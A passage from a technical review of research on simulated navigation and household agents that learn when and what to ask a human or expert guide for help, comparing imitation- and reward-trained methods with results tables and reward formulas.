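Removing the reason classifier barely changed the success rate in a separate set of unseen homes (45.7% without it, 45.4% with it), but it raised the number of requests per task from 4.5 to 8.1. In the training homes, it lowered the success rate from 86.1% to 69.5%. Nguyen and Daumé suggest that the agent's poorer navigation gave the help policy more examples of needing help, and that this made up for the poorer navigation in unseen homes. As in VNLA, an agent that masters its training homes runs out of situations from which it could learn to ask.

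### Asking or following

Following replies was a bigger bottleneck for the HANNA agent than deciding when to ask. In the test reported in the last row of the HANNA table, the navigation teacher took over whenever the agent was following a reply, while the agent still decided when to ask and where to go between routes. Success in unseen homes rose from 45.4% to 79.0% in the recommended evaluation. Learning when to ask had added only 9.5 points over asking at random.

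No matching test used perfect asking, because the retrospective teacher can evaluate the start of a search only after the search has ended. The benefit of better asking for an agent that still misreads directions is therefore unknown. For an agent that follows directions perfectly, better asking and searching together could add at most the remaining 21 points.

VNLA reports a different result. Nguyen and colleagues also trained an agent whose guide sent the sentence and then made the next four moves for it, so the agent could not misread anything. This agent did no better than the one that had to carry out the directions on its own.

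| | VNLA | HANNA |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent can ask | Anywhere | Near the start of a known route |
| What the reply contains | Stock phrases for the next four moves | Human-written directions and pictures |
| Limit on requests | Fixed budget | None, apart from distance and time |
| Gain from learned over random timing, unseen homes | 9.5 points | 10.4 / 9.5 points |
| Gain from perfect following, unseen homes | About 0 | 36.1 / 33.6 points |

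The kind of reply probably explains most of the difference. An agent can carry out "turn 60 degrees right, go forward" without recognising anything, but to follow "come to the coffee table" it has to find the coffee table. The VNLA agent failed mainly on steps where it had no guidance, and its budget left it without guidance for at least 60% of the allowed time on average.

The pictures in the HANNA replies also accounted for much of the agent's success. In the recommended evaluation, the agent succeeded in 29.9% of tasks in unseen homes with pictures alone, and adding written directions raised this to 45.4%. In the training homes, written directions added only about two points, because the agent could often recognise the place in the picture and find its own way there. Written directions are most useful in an unknown building, though the agent was also worst at following them there.

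### How far following has come since 2019

The replies in HANNA are R2R directions, so progress on R2R is the closest available measure of the skill its agent lacked. The best success rate in the R2R test buildings rose from 20% for the first agent to 69% in 2022 and 80% in 2023, according to *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). That paper's own navigator reached 85%, one point below people. On SPL, which also accounts for path length, it scored 78% and people scored 76%.

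Much of that gain came from more and better training text. People had written only about 14,000 training instructions for R2R, so Wang and colleagues trained one model to write directions for unlabelled routes and another to follow them. If the follower retraced the original route, the directions were probably good, and the researchers used them to train a better writer. The new writer then replaced the bad directions, and the cycle repeated. After three rounds they had 20 million instructions in 860 environments. A model that selects its own training text may favour wording it can already follow, but people wrote the directions in the R2R test, so the result does not depend on the model's selections.

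Some more recent systems do not reach that level. *Uncertainty-Aware Gaussian Map for Vision-Language Navigation* reports a 2026 navigator with 78% success in the R2R validation homes, which are also unseen. *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (2026) reports 77% in the same homes and 74% in the test buildings. Its navigator has fewer than half a billion parameters, whereas Wang and colleagues used a vision model with six billion.

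General skill with language is not enough to navigate well. In *Learning to Retrieve Navigable Candidates for Efficient Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026), a navigator built on the language model Qwen3 succeeded in 18.2% of tasks in the validation homes, and a method that narrows its choices raised this to 23.4%. The first R2R agent had succeeded in 21.8% in those homes.

Agents also do worse when they steer through continuous space instead of jumping between photographed viewpoints. Wang and colleagues' navigator succeeded in 64% of such tests. In the unseen validation homes, *Qwen-VLA* (2026), a model that also controls robots, reached 57.5%, and the two-billion-parameter model in *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) reached 53.3%.

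These results suggest that a HANNA agent built today would follow its guides much better than the 2019 agent, which learned from fewer than 9,000 human-written instructions in 51 homes. Wang and colleagues did not test this, because none of their seven tasks lets the agent ask for help. A fair test would need a new split of the homes. All 17 homes that HANNA holds back are among the 72 that R2R uses for training and validation, and only 11 of the 72 are validation homes. A navigator trained on R2R would therefore already have trained in at least six of HANNA's supposedly unseen homes.

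Navigators that follow directions better still have reason to ask for them. Wang and colleagues' navigator succeeded in 85% of test tasks when it had step-by-step directions, but in only 61% on REVERIE, a task set in the same buildings that describes a distant object instead of the route to it. The two tasks differ in other ways, but the 24-point gap suggests that directions are still useful.

### What the imitators learned about asking

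Imitation made these experiments practical, with training on a single graphics card taking about 17 hours for a VNLA agent and about nine for a HANNA agent. The results show that a network can learn from camera images to ask for help at roughly the moments a rule would choose, and that the timing it learns still helps in buildings it has never seen.

These results do not show that the agent has learned what a request is worth. The VNLA agent's 34.5% is close to the rule-based teacher's 35.0%, which means the rule was easy to copy, not that it was good. Nguyen and colleagues mention that other settings gave a teacher that had a higher success rate but was harder to imitate, so they chose their settings partly for ease of learning.

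The HANNA definition of being lost has a similar limit, because an agent that makes even a little progress does not count as lost. If an agent wanders for 30 steps and ends up one metre closer to its target, it does not count as lost when it set out, even if a guide standing next to it could have sent it straight there. Under the rule for the grid, asking would have been well worth it. Nguyen and Daumé prove that their teacher is the right one for getting the agent closer at some point, but their proof does not cover how much closer or how soon.

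The labels for requests depend little on the value of an answer. If the VNLA guide had given random sentences during training, the navigation teacher would still have controlled the agent for four steps after each request, and the off-course and stuck rules would still have marked requests as right in the same situations. The agent could have learned to ignore the sentences and go on asking for them. In HANNA, useless directions would have left the agent lost more often, so the teacher would have labeled more steps as times to ask. The VNLA guide's directions were always correct, but some of HANNA's may have been wrong, since Anderson, Wu and colleagues noticed that the people who wrote the R2R directions occasionally confused left and right. Neither study trained its agent to judge whether a reply was worth following.

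An imitator also cannot adjust if asking for help starts to carry a larger penalty. The VNLA help policy takes the number of remaining requests as input, but four of the five rules apply in the same way whether the agent has one left or three. To make it ask less often, a designer would have to write new rules and retrain it, whereas an agent that loses reward for each request can in principle learn on its own which requests to drop.

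## Experiments in simulated homes: asking learned from reward

In three projects from 2021 and 2022, researchers let agents in simulated homes learn from reward when to ask for help, instead of labelling the right moments. The projects differ in what the agent can ask for and in the penalty for each request.

### Choosing what to ask for

*A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information* (Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé, 2021) lets the agent choose what kind of help to request, which the VNLA and HANNA agents could not do. With its method, HARI (Human-Assisted Reinforced Interaction), the agent can request a description of its current location, a fuller description of the goal, or a subgoal, which is a place about halfway along the shortest path to the goal. In the paper's example, a robot looking for a rice cooker can learn that it is in the living room next to a couch,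 that the cooker is in the kitchen next to a sink, or that it should first find the statue in the hallway.

The agent has a navigation policy and a help policy that decides when the navigation policy acts. The researchers first train the navigation policy to imitate a shortest-path program, then freeze it. At each step, the help policy can make one of the three requests, let the navigation policy make a move, or declare the current goal finished. A new subgoal goes on top of a stack. The agent works on the top item until the help policy declares it finished, then returns to the one below. In the main experiments, the stack holds two items, the original goal and one subgoal.

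The homes come from Matterport3D, but instead of photographs the agent receives a list with the room's name and up to 20 nearby objects. After the navigation policy has learned from full lists, the researchers shorten them to imitate a robot that sees less well in a real home, and the agent has to ask for a full one. The agent also has to reach the exact place the requester has in mind, even if other places fit the description, so a fuller description of the goal can resolve an ambiguity that searching could not.

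The agent receives a penalty of 0.01 for each move and each request. When it stops, it receives a further penalty equal to the number of steps left to the goal. These penalties imply that a request is worthwhile if it saves more than one move, or if it brings the agent's final position closer to the goal by more than a hundredth of a step on average. The researchers also used potential-based shaping, with the distance to the goal as the potential, so that the agent learns after each move whether it got closer.

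Unlike the help policies of VNLA and HANNA, this one was trained partly in homes that were new to the navigation policy, so it learned with an agent that actually got lost.

The table shows success rates in percent.

| How the agent asks | Familiar home, new starting room | Familiar home, new kind of object | Unseen home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 43.4 | 16.4 | 3.0 |
| For full descriptions at every step | 97.8 | 81.7 | 9.4 |
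| At random, as often as the learned policy | 78.8 | 68.5 | 12.7 |
| When the learned policy decides | 85.8 | 78.2 | 19.8 |
| Same, but the guide picks the kind of help at random | 81.1 | 71.2 | 16.1 |
| Same, but the agent reaches every subgoal perfectly | 94.3 | 95.1 | 92.6 |

Asking for help raised the agent's success rate in unseen homes almost sevenfold, to about 20%. Good timing accounts for 7.1 points of the gain, since success was only 12.7% when the agent made the same number of requests at random times. Choosing the right kind of help mattered less, as success fell by 3.7 points when the guide ignored the agent's choice and gave one of the three kinds at random.

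Navigation was a much bigger obstacle, as it had been for HANNA. An agent that could reach every subgoal would have succeeded in 92.6% of tasks in unseen homes.

Nobody showed the agent when to ask, but its requests followed a sensible pattern. It asked about the goal once, at the first step, and asked for most subgoals in the middle of the search, after it had failed to reach the goal directly. It also asked for about three and a half times as many subgoals when searching unseen homes as when searching for new objects in familiar homes.

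But the agent did not find the best policy under its penalties. In familiar homes with a new starting room, asking for full descriptions at every step raised success by 12 percentage points over the learned policy. It took about seven more requests per task, which added 0.07 in penalties. Each failure carries a penalty of at least 1, so avoiding 12 failures in 100 tasks saves at least 0.12 per task. This comparison is rough because the paper averages the number of requests over all three tests. Nguyen and colleagues also found that success in these homes fell from 92.2% to 83.2% as they enlarged the stack from one item to three, although a larger stack only adds options. They concluded that the agent had learned to overestimate the value of subgoals. In unseen homes, the larger stack raised success from 12.5% to 33.5%.

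When the researchers raised the penalty for every move and request to 0.5, the agent stopped at the first step and failed every task. Lower penalties led to more requests for subgoals and higher success, especially in unseen homes. Because moves and requests always carried the same penalty, the test doesn't isolate the effect of penalizing requests more heavily.

### Letting an expert take over

The HARI agent has to act on the guidance it receives, whereas in expert takeover an expert acts in the agent's place, as Clouse's trainer did. In an early version, from *Should artificial agents ask for help in human-robot collaborative problem-solving?* (2020), the expert played whenever the estimated value of the agent's best action fell below a fixed threshold. *Ask4Help* (Singh, Weihs and colleagues, 2022) replaced the threshold with a policy learned from reward.

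The agent combines an existing navigator, trained without help and left unchanged, with a small added network. At each step, this network uses the navigator's memory to select whether the navigator or the expert chooses the next action, so it can also return control to the navigator after the expert has taken over. During training, the expert is a program that has access to the shortest path.

A guide who takes over has to steer while watching through the agent's camera, which probably takes more attention than giving directions. The frozen navigator also learns nothing from the help, so it may call the expert again from the same spot. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this would frustrate users.

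The reward consists entirely of penalties. The agent loses 10 if it fails, 1 the first time it asks during a task, and 0.01 for every step the expert takes. The penalty for the first request is much larger than the penalty per step because the main burden on the expert is being interrupted, and each further step adds little. If the expert takes 17 steps, which was the average in one test, the total penalty for help is 1.17. Ignoring the discount, help is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 11.7 percentage points.

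Some users mind interruptions more than others, so the researchers trained one policy for 30 different rewards. The penalty for failure ranges from 1 to 30, and each training task uses a value chosen at random. The network receives a code for that value, and after training the user can pick a code to make the agent ask more or less. With a failure penalty of 30, the same 17 expert steps are worthwhile for a gain of only 3.9 points. With a penalty of 1, asking is never worthwhile, because the first request is penalized as much as failing.

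In RoboTHOR, a collection of simulated homes, these settings gave the following results on object search:

| Steps taken by the expert (%) | Success in unseen homes (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52 |
| 4 | about 68 |
| 12 | 86 |
| 17 | over 92 |

An agent that called the expert at random needed help with 41% of its steps to exceed 90% success. In a harder task, putting a rearranged room back in order, success rose from 6.9% to 90.4% when the expert took 39% of the steps.

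The policy also worked with worse experts than the one it had trained with. It succeeded in 82.1% of searches when each expert action had a 40% chance of being replaced by a random one. When 11 of the researchers' colleagues acted as experts, it succeeded in 81.6% of 131 tasks, compared with 87.7% when the program did and 55.7% without help.

### How much help is 12 percent?

The expert's share of the steps understates its contribution. In the test with 86% success, the navigator took 157 steps on average and the expert took 17. The researchers also trained a help policy for a navigator that moved at random. With that navigator, the expert took 99% of the steps and needed about 27 per task. By this rough comparison, the expert's 17 steps amount to more than half of the work of finding the object.

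The agent searches for so long on its own because the reward doesn't penalize the steps it takes itself, as in the grid example where only success counts. SPL, which takes account of path length, rose only from 24.7% to 32.8% with the expert's help, although it reached 67.7% when the expert did nearly all the walking. Singh and colleagues consider late requests correct because they think an agent with a good policy should ask only when it has searched the home thoroughly and is sure that it can't find the object alone, though someone waiting for their keys might prefer it to ask sooner.

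### Asking whether the object is in view

An agent may also be looking at an apple without recognising it. In *Good Time to Ask*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) let an agent ask whether its target is in view. The reply marks any pixels in the camera image that belong to the target, so the guide has to recognise the object but doesn't need to know the building.

The agent searches for objects in kitchens in AI2-THOR, a simulator of indoor scenes. A single network chooses both movements and requests for help. The agent receives a reward of 10 for finding the object and loses 0.01 for every step, including requests, so asking carries no extra penalty. The discount factor of 0.99 penalizes delay more heavily. When the agent is about to find its target, one step of delay reduces the discounted reward by 0.1, ten times the explicit penalty (a calculation from the paper's settings).

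The researchers varied how often the guide was available during training, and told the agent at each step whether it was there. In unseen kitchens with familiar objects, the success rates were:

| Training tasks with a guide (%) | Success with the guide (%) | Success without the guide (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | not tested | 18.6 |
| 25 | 35.7 | 23.1 |
| 75 | 50.1 | 18.1 |
| 100 | 71.4 | 1.3 |

An agent that always had a guide in training performed very poorly without one. Making the guide occasionally unavailable during training prevented this, but the agents then benefited less from having one. When both the kitchen and the object were unfamiliar, these agents succeeded in fewer than 9% of tasks even with help, compared with 11.9% for the agent trained without a guide.

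### Measuring the quality of a request

Zhang and colleagues also wanted to know whether the agent asked at useful moments. They measured uncertainty about the object's location as

$$\lambda_i = \sum_p \Phi_i(p) - \max_p \Phi_i(p),$$

where $\Phi_i(p)$ is the likelihood at step $i$ that the object is at position $p$. Every position starts at 1. When the agent sees a position without the object, the likelihood falls by 1 if the position is within 1 metre, by less if it is between 1 and 2 metres away, and not at all if it is farther. A reply removes the remaining likelihood from every visible position that doesn't hold the object.

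Suppose there are 200 possible positions, so the uncertainty starts at 199. The agent looks at 10 empty positions within 1 metre and 20 at 1.5 metres. Looking lowers the uncertainty by 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20, and asking lowers it by another 10. If the object is in view, the likelihood also falls everywhere else.

The researchers then counted three kinds of poor request. Consecutive requests come directly after another request. Vapid requests are made when uncertainty is already below 10% of its starting value. Insignificant requests lower uncertainty by less than 2. The agent that always had a guide almost never asked twice in a row in unseen kitchens, but requests made up 42% of its actions there. Of these requests, 70% were vapid and 94% insignificant.

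Zhang and colleagues partly blame the measure, which assumes that the agent remembers everything it has seen. Another of their tests suggests a further reason. When the guide answered only yes or no, success in unseen kitchens was 23.7%, compared with 71.4% with marked pixels. Both kinds of reply tell the agent whether the object is in view, so much of the benefit of marked pixels may come from seeing exactly where the object is while walking towards it. The measure counts requests made for that purpose as wasted, since the object's location is already known. The agent may also have found the yes-or-no reply, a single number, harder to learn from than a marked image.

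### The three designs compared

The success rates below are for unseen homes or kitchens. They can't be ranked against one another, because the tasks and the rules for success differ.

| | HARI | Ask4Help, object search | Good Time to Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of help | Description of the agent's location or the goal, or a subgoal | The expert's next action | The target's pixels in the current view |
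| Price of a request | 0.01, the same as a move | 1 for the first, plus 0.01 per expert step | 0.01, the same as a move |
| Cost of failure | 1 for each step still separating the agent from the goal | 10 | Loss of a reward of 10 |
| Who acts after the request | The agent | The expert | The agent |
| Success without help (%) | 3.0 | 52 | 18.6 |
| Success with help (%) | 19.8 | 86 | 71.4 |
| Help used | 4.8 requests and 11.1 moves per task, averaged over all tests | 17 expert steps and 157 agent steps per task | 42% of all actions |

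### Does reward replace hand-written rules?

Singh and colleagues object to imitation because a person's criteria for when to ask may not suit the agent, and their results give some support to this. With the expert limited to 20 steps per task, the learned policy succeeded in 70% of searches, compared with 61% for a rule that asked whenever the agent's two best actions had similar probabilities.

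Their other rules were weaker baselines. One let the navigator search for up to 40 steps, then gave the expert up to 40 and ended the task. The best version succeeded in 82.3% of tasks. The researchers did not try a rule that lets the navigator search for about 150 steps before the expert finishes the task, which is closer to what their own policy did on average. None of the three groups compared learning from reward with learning from teachers like those of VNLA and HANNA on the same task with the same kind of help.

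Learning from reward frees the designer from specifying when to ask, but the penalties in the reward still largely determine when the agent asks. The HARI agent is penalized for its own moves and asks about the goal at the first step. Ask4Help doesn't penalize the navigator's steps, and its agent asks late. In *Good Time to Ask*, the penalty for a request is no larger than the penalty for a turn of the head, and the agent asks constantly. The researchers set all these penalties without basing them on how much an interruption or a delay burdens a real person. Still, a penalty is easier to explain to a user than five rules about entropy and distance, and Ask4Help lets users change the balance of penalties without retraining.

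Penalties alone may also give the agent too little to learn from. In the room-rearrangement task, the navigator failed about 93% of the time, and Singh and colleagues found that they could not train the help policy with a penalty for failure. They replaced that penalty with a more detailed reward designed for the task and also changed the penalties for requests.

Rules can also be part of the reward. *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) trains an agent to interact with a user. Most actions carry a penalty of 1, but any action that breaks the required order, such as checking information the user hasn't yet given, carries a penalty of 50. The agent starts from a policy learned by imitation. After 10,000 training episodes, an agent that had learned from reward alone still performed worse than the imitation-trained agent had at the start.

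### Successors since 2025

Much of the later work reduces the help needed during training. Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, trained a help policy for language-model agents with a fixed budget of interventions, such as calls to a more powerful model. They recorded the agent's behaviour, used estimated rewards to work out when help would have been most useful, and trained the policy to imitate that timing, which combines imitation with learning from reward. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) also uses recordings, from 134 episodes in which a simulated robot explored difficult terrain and human operators could give it waypoints when it got stuck.

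Outside navigation, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gave software agents a reward for each call to a human and another at the end for how much of the missing information they had requested. Agents trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in programming tasks, and those trained only on programming tasks asked better questions in database tasks. The paper concludes that knowing when to ask is a general skill. The evidence comes from two kinds of computer work, with 30 test tasks in each, and doesn't show that the skill would carry over to searching a house.

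*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest challenge to the earlier results. The agent masters its training tasks alone and has access to the expert only in the test, where the tasks are unfamiliar. The 19 environments include grid worlds, video games and a robot arm, but no homes. Each expert step reduces the agent's reward by a fraction $\alpha$ of the average reward per step that the expert would earn, so leaving everything to the expert earns about zero when $\alpha$ is 1. The researchers score each method over a range of $\alpha$ values so that the result doesn't depend on a single choice of $\alpha$.

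The researchers had to choose among help policies without access to an expert or the test tasks, so they simulated both roles. A deliberately undertrained agent stood in for the learner, and the fully trained agent stood in for the expert. This simulation picked good policies from the candidates, but no method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. In several environments, asking at random with a well-chosen probability beat more elaborate methods. In Ask4Help, by contrast, the learned policy beat random requests at every level of help.

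Practice with the expert probably explains much of this difference. As an upper limit only, Danesh and colleagues let a policy learn from reward with the real expert on the test tasks, and it did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments. The HARI and Ask4Help agents had practised with the same kind of guide they met in the test, although in different homes. Their results therefore support learning from reward where such practice is possible, but provide little evidence about agents that first meet a guide after training.

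Danesh and colleagues also found that the reward-trained policies did better in 15 environments when they received the agent's raw observations than when they received only its internal features or action probabilities. An agent trained to work alone apparently doesn't represent its uncertainty in a form that is easy to read. Ask4Help's added network receives only the navigator's memory, so it may miss signs of trouble that are visible in the camera image.

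## Experiments with agents that word their own questions

The agents in simulated homes decided whether to ask for help and, at most, chose among three fixed kinds. An agent that words its own question also has to decide what to ask about, and it may ask something useless, such as "Is it the red cup?" when every cup in the house is red. Researchers need a guide that can answer whatever the agent asks and, if they want to reward good questions, a way to recognise them. In most recent work, language models both answer the questions and judge them.

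### Where it is and which one is meant

An agent told to fetch a cup may not know where the cups are, or it may have found four cups and not know which one the requester wants. It can find the cups by searching or by asking anyone who knows the house, but it can learn which cup is meant only from the requester.

*SAIN* (2026), a navigation system for mobile robots, uses separate questions to get information about the target, find the route and tell similar objects apart. In DialNav, one of the tasks in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026), the agent asks about the route by typing descriptions and questions to a guide, a model that has the destination, an atlas of the building and previews of routes. The guide has to infer the agent's position from the descriptions, so a careless one can lead to wrong directions. In VNLA, the agent sent only a signal that it needed help, and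 the guide already knew its position.

The best time to ask also differs. On the 10-by-10 grid, directions helped most when given before the search began. But the agent often has to see the cups and learn how they differ before it can ask a question such as "Is it the red one?"

### An early agent that wrote its own answers

*ELBA* (Shen, Bis and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that could ask free-form questions during household tasks such as boiling a potato. The agent considered asking when its probabilities for the next action or object were spread too evenly. One language model predicted the coming subgoals, such as "pick up the potato", and another turned them into questions. A scoring network picked a question and answer that suited the situation, and the agent asked only if the answer made it more certain.

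The answers to the agent's free-form questions came from its own planner before it asked, so they added no outside information. The agent could also ask template questions such as "Where is the [object]?", some of which drew on the simulator's data. In unseen rooms, it succeeded in 4.9% of tasks with no questions or only one kind, and in 5.7% with both kinds available. In familiar rooms, an agent that asked every three steps did better than one that asked when confused, but it asked 102 questions per task instead of 44.

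### Four cups, two questions

In an invented example, a kitchen has a red cup and a green cup on the counter and another of each on the table. The requester wants one of the four, each equally likely, and answers only yes or no. "Is it red?" leaves two cups whatever the answer, and "Is it on the counter?" then leaves one. Two questions are the best possible, because $q$ yes-or-no answers can tell apart at most $2^q$ cups.

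An agent that asks worse questions needs more of them on average. If it asks about one cup at a time, starting with "Is it the red cup on the counter?", it may identify the right cup with the first question, but it may also need three, and the average is 2.25. It has no better option if the four cups have different colours and stand together on one table, and it can name only one colour per question.

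An agent that guesses without asking anything has a 25% chance of success. One good question raises this to 50%, and two raise it to 100%. The first question adds only half as much as the second, so an agent that judges each question by its immediate gain will undervalue the first.

### Ask-to-Act: a reward for each useful question

Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained an agent on tasks of this kind, which they call Ask-to-Act. A typical instruction is "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table", when the requester wants one particular cup. The candidates may differ in appearance, location, size or some combination of these. The agent has to find them, ask about them, and deliver the right one to the requested place.

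The researchers used 63 simulated scenes for training and 20 for testing. At each step, the agent receives a camera image and either picks one of 116 ready-made skills, such as going to the coffee table or picking up an apple, or asks a question. The simulator carries out the skills, so the agent doesn't have to learn to walk or grip. Each question must take one of three yes-or-no forms, asking whether the object has a certain appearance, location or size.

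The agent is a version of LLaVA-OneVision, a half-billion-parameter model that takes in images and text. It writes each action as a string of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which puts questions at a disadvantage because they tend to be longer than commands. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token command gets 0.73 and a ten-token question gets 0.35. The researchers correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them.

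To create the reward, they give another language model, Llama-3, information that the agent lacks: what is in the scene, where everything is, and which object the requester wants. Llama-3 then lists the subgoals of the task and every sequence of questions that would identify the target. During training, the agent's reward at each step depends on these lists:

$$r_t = 10\,S + 2.5\,G + u\,Q - 0.05\,B - 0.01$$

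Here $S$ is 1 if the agent completes the task, $G$ is 1 if it reaches a subgoal, $Q$ is 1 if it asks a useful question, and $B$ is 1 if it asks a question beyond its budget; each is 0 otherwise. The value of a useful question, $u$, is 1 divided by the number of questions the task requires, so each of the two questions in the four-cup example has a value of 0.5. The budget is normally the minimum number of questions required. Because the questions follow fixed forms, the researchers can compute answers and rewards in advance and don't have to run Llama-3 during the 50 million training steps.

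This reward penalizes surplus questions only lightly. Each question over the budget lowers it by 0.06, including the usual step penalty. Without discounting, a surplus question increases the expected reward if the answer raises the chance of success by more than 0.6 percentage points (calculated from the published weights).

### What the agent learned

The tests had two parts. "Unseen scenes" set familiar kinds of task in new scenes. "Unseen tasks" also required more questions than in training, for example because the agent had to tell apart three or four objects instead of two. Besides success, the researchers measured efficiency with the score

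$$\frac{S}{1 + |q_{\text{rel}} - K| + q_{\text{irr}}},$$

where $q_{\text{rel}}$ and $q_{\text{irr}}$ are the numbers of relevant and irrelevant questions, and $K$ is the number required. A successful agent that asks one question too many scores 0.5.

The first figure in each table cell is for unseen scenes and the second is for unseen tasks. The GPT-4o agents received no training for the task, only prompts, some of which included worked examples.

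| Agent | Success (%) | Efficiency (%) | Questions asked per question required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full list of objects, no examples | 56.1 / 47.3 | 50.5 / 37.4 | 3.2 / 2.3 |
| GPT-4o, full list of objects, with examples | 96.2 / 94.7 | 49.7 / 35.6 | 2.3 / 1.9 |
| GPT-4o, list of objects found so far, with examples | 61.8 / 49.2 | 46.9 / 32.2 | 3.2 / 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, camera images | 25.2 / 19.8 | 20.1 / 12.5 | 1.9 / 1.1 |
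| LLaVA-OneVision, trained by imitation | 48.2 / 34.1 | 46.9 / 26.1 | 1.5 / 0.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, trained on the reward | 89.8 / 65.2 | 63.2 / 32.4 | 2.6 / 2.5 |

Ramrakhya and colleagues state that their agent beat all baselines by 19.1 to 40.3 percentage points, but these margins don't match the difference between any two rows of their results. In unseen scenes, the reward-trained agent beat the imitation-trained one by 41.6 points and the best of the other agents that had to explore by 28.0 points. In unseen tasks, the margins were 31.1 and 16.0 points. GPT-4o with a full list of objects and worked examples did better than the reward-trained agent, so the claim about all baselines is true only if that baseline is excluded.

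In unseen scenes, the trained agent asked 2.6 times as many questions as necessary. If it had spread the surplus evenly over its tasks, its efficiency score would have been at most 39% of its success rate. It was actually 70%, so the agent probably solved many tasks with few surplus questions and asked a great many in others.

The researchers also trained the same model with simpler rewards and compared it with a program that picked a candidate at random and carried it to the right place without error.

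| Training | Success, unseen scenes / unseen tasks (%) | Questions asked per question required |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Reward for programmed subgoals | 34.9 / 16.5 | 3.8 / 2.9 |
| Full reward, but unable to ask | 33.7 / 22.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Full reward | 89.8 / 65.2 | 2.6 / 2.5 |
| None (random choice of object) | 37.3 / 23.7 | not applicable |

An agent rewarded only for subgoals, such as reaching and picking up the right cup, did slightly worse than random choice, even though it asked 3.8 times as many questions as necessary in unseen scenes. Asking often therefore doesn't show that an agent has learned what to ask or how to use the reply.

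This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward for questions, because the full reward also encourages the agent to explore more before it chooses. Llama-3's subgoals can include searching for all the cups, while the programmed ones cover only the target.

Ramrakhya and colleagues trained separate agents that could ask one, two or four questions more than the minimum without a penalty. Agents with a larger allowance succeeded more often but also asked more questions. Designers could therefore let users choose between fewer interruptions and more reliable results, but with this method each setting needs its own training run.

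### ESearch-R1: a question or a walk

A step in Ask-to-Act carries the same small penalty however far the agent travels. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *ESearch-R1*, instead trained an agent to weigh asking against travelling. It searches simulated rooms for one of two to five similar objects. It can go somewhere, ask a question, look up its own record of what it has seen, or declare the object found. Travelling carries a penalty of 1 per unit of distance, and a look in the record carries one of 0.01. The penalty for a question is

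$$0.5\,(1 + 0.2N),$$

where $N$ is the number of questions already asked. The first question therefore costs 0.5, and the sixth costs 1, as much as a unit of travel.

The simulated requester answers the first question in detail, for example "It's the red one near the sink", but the probability of a useful answer then falls exponentially with each question. In the four-cup kitchen, one early question could identify the cup, while a series of vague ones would incur a growing penalty with less and less chance of a useful answer.

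Training had two stages. The agent, based on the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first imitated 800 searches by a planner that knew where everything was, with written reasons added by a language model. It then learned from reward through a method called HC-GRPO. For each task, the agent makes a group of attempts, and the algorithm scores attempt $i$ against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for the outcome minus all penalties, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these returns in the group. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid division by zero.) Suppose a group has two attempts that both find the right cup, one with penalties of 1 and the other with penalties of 3. The reward for success is 1, so the returns are 0 and -2, and the scores are 1 and -1. The algorithm makes the choices in the attempt with lower penalties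 more probable. It also limits the size of each change and penalises the policy for moving far from what it learned by imitation.

Under the published settings, the trained agent would have scored better by giving up at once, as the HARI agent did under high penalties. Failure earns -0.1, while successful searches returned -0.6 on average because their penalties averaged 1.6. The agent may have kept searching because the second stage was short and held it close to the imitated policy, or because the actual settings differed from the published ones.

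The tests covered 330 tasks in 30 unseen scenes. In the table, "prompted" means the model had no training for the task and wrote out its reasoning before each action. Embodied-Reasoner is an earlier method for training agents to reason during a search.

| Agent | Success (%) | Average penalty in successful searches |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: ask once, then search | 18.9 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted | 21.3 | 3.7 |
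| Ask-to-Act method, adapted | 44.0 | 3.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, prompted | 56.5 | 2.5 |
| Embodied-Reasoner, adapted | 57.3 | 3.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, prompted | 58.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, prompted | 60.0 | 3.3 |
| ESearch-R1 | 61.5 | 1.6 |

ESearch-R1's lead in success rate is smaller than the variation between runs, so its real advantage is a lower average penalty. Zhou and colleagues report a reduction of about 50% relative to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the reduction is 36% to 38% relative to the two Gemini models. The averages leave out failed searches, so each agent's figure covers a different set of tasks. Imitation alone already gave a success rate of 59.2% and an average penalty of 2.3, so learning from reward mostly lowered the penalty.

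Without the ability to ask, ESearch-R1 succeeded in only 10.5% of tasks. An agent that found all the candidates and picked one at random would be right 20% to 50% of the time, so the lack of answers can't fully explain the low score. The agent may have come to depend on a guide, as in *Good Time to Ask*. The fixed rule also did badly, even though it always asked the first question, which gets the most detailed answer. Using the answer seems to have been harder than getting it, as with HANNA.

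### Short answers or long ones

A detailed reply saves questions but takes the requester more effort. In *ProCompNav*, Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared open-ended and yes-or-no questions in searches for one particular object, such as a cabinet, among several of its kind. Their agent explores until it has found five candidates or taken 400 steps. It then picks the two that look most alike, searches for a feature that they share and other candidates lack, and asks whether the target has it. The answer rules out either the candidates with that feature or those without it, and the agent repeats this until one candidate remains. All the methods below used the same model, and another model that could see a picture of the target played the requester.

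| Method | Success in unseen tests (%) | Questions per task | Total length of replies (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions, each candidate judged as found | 8.9 | 1.3 | 122.8 |
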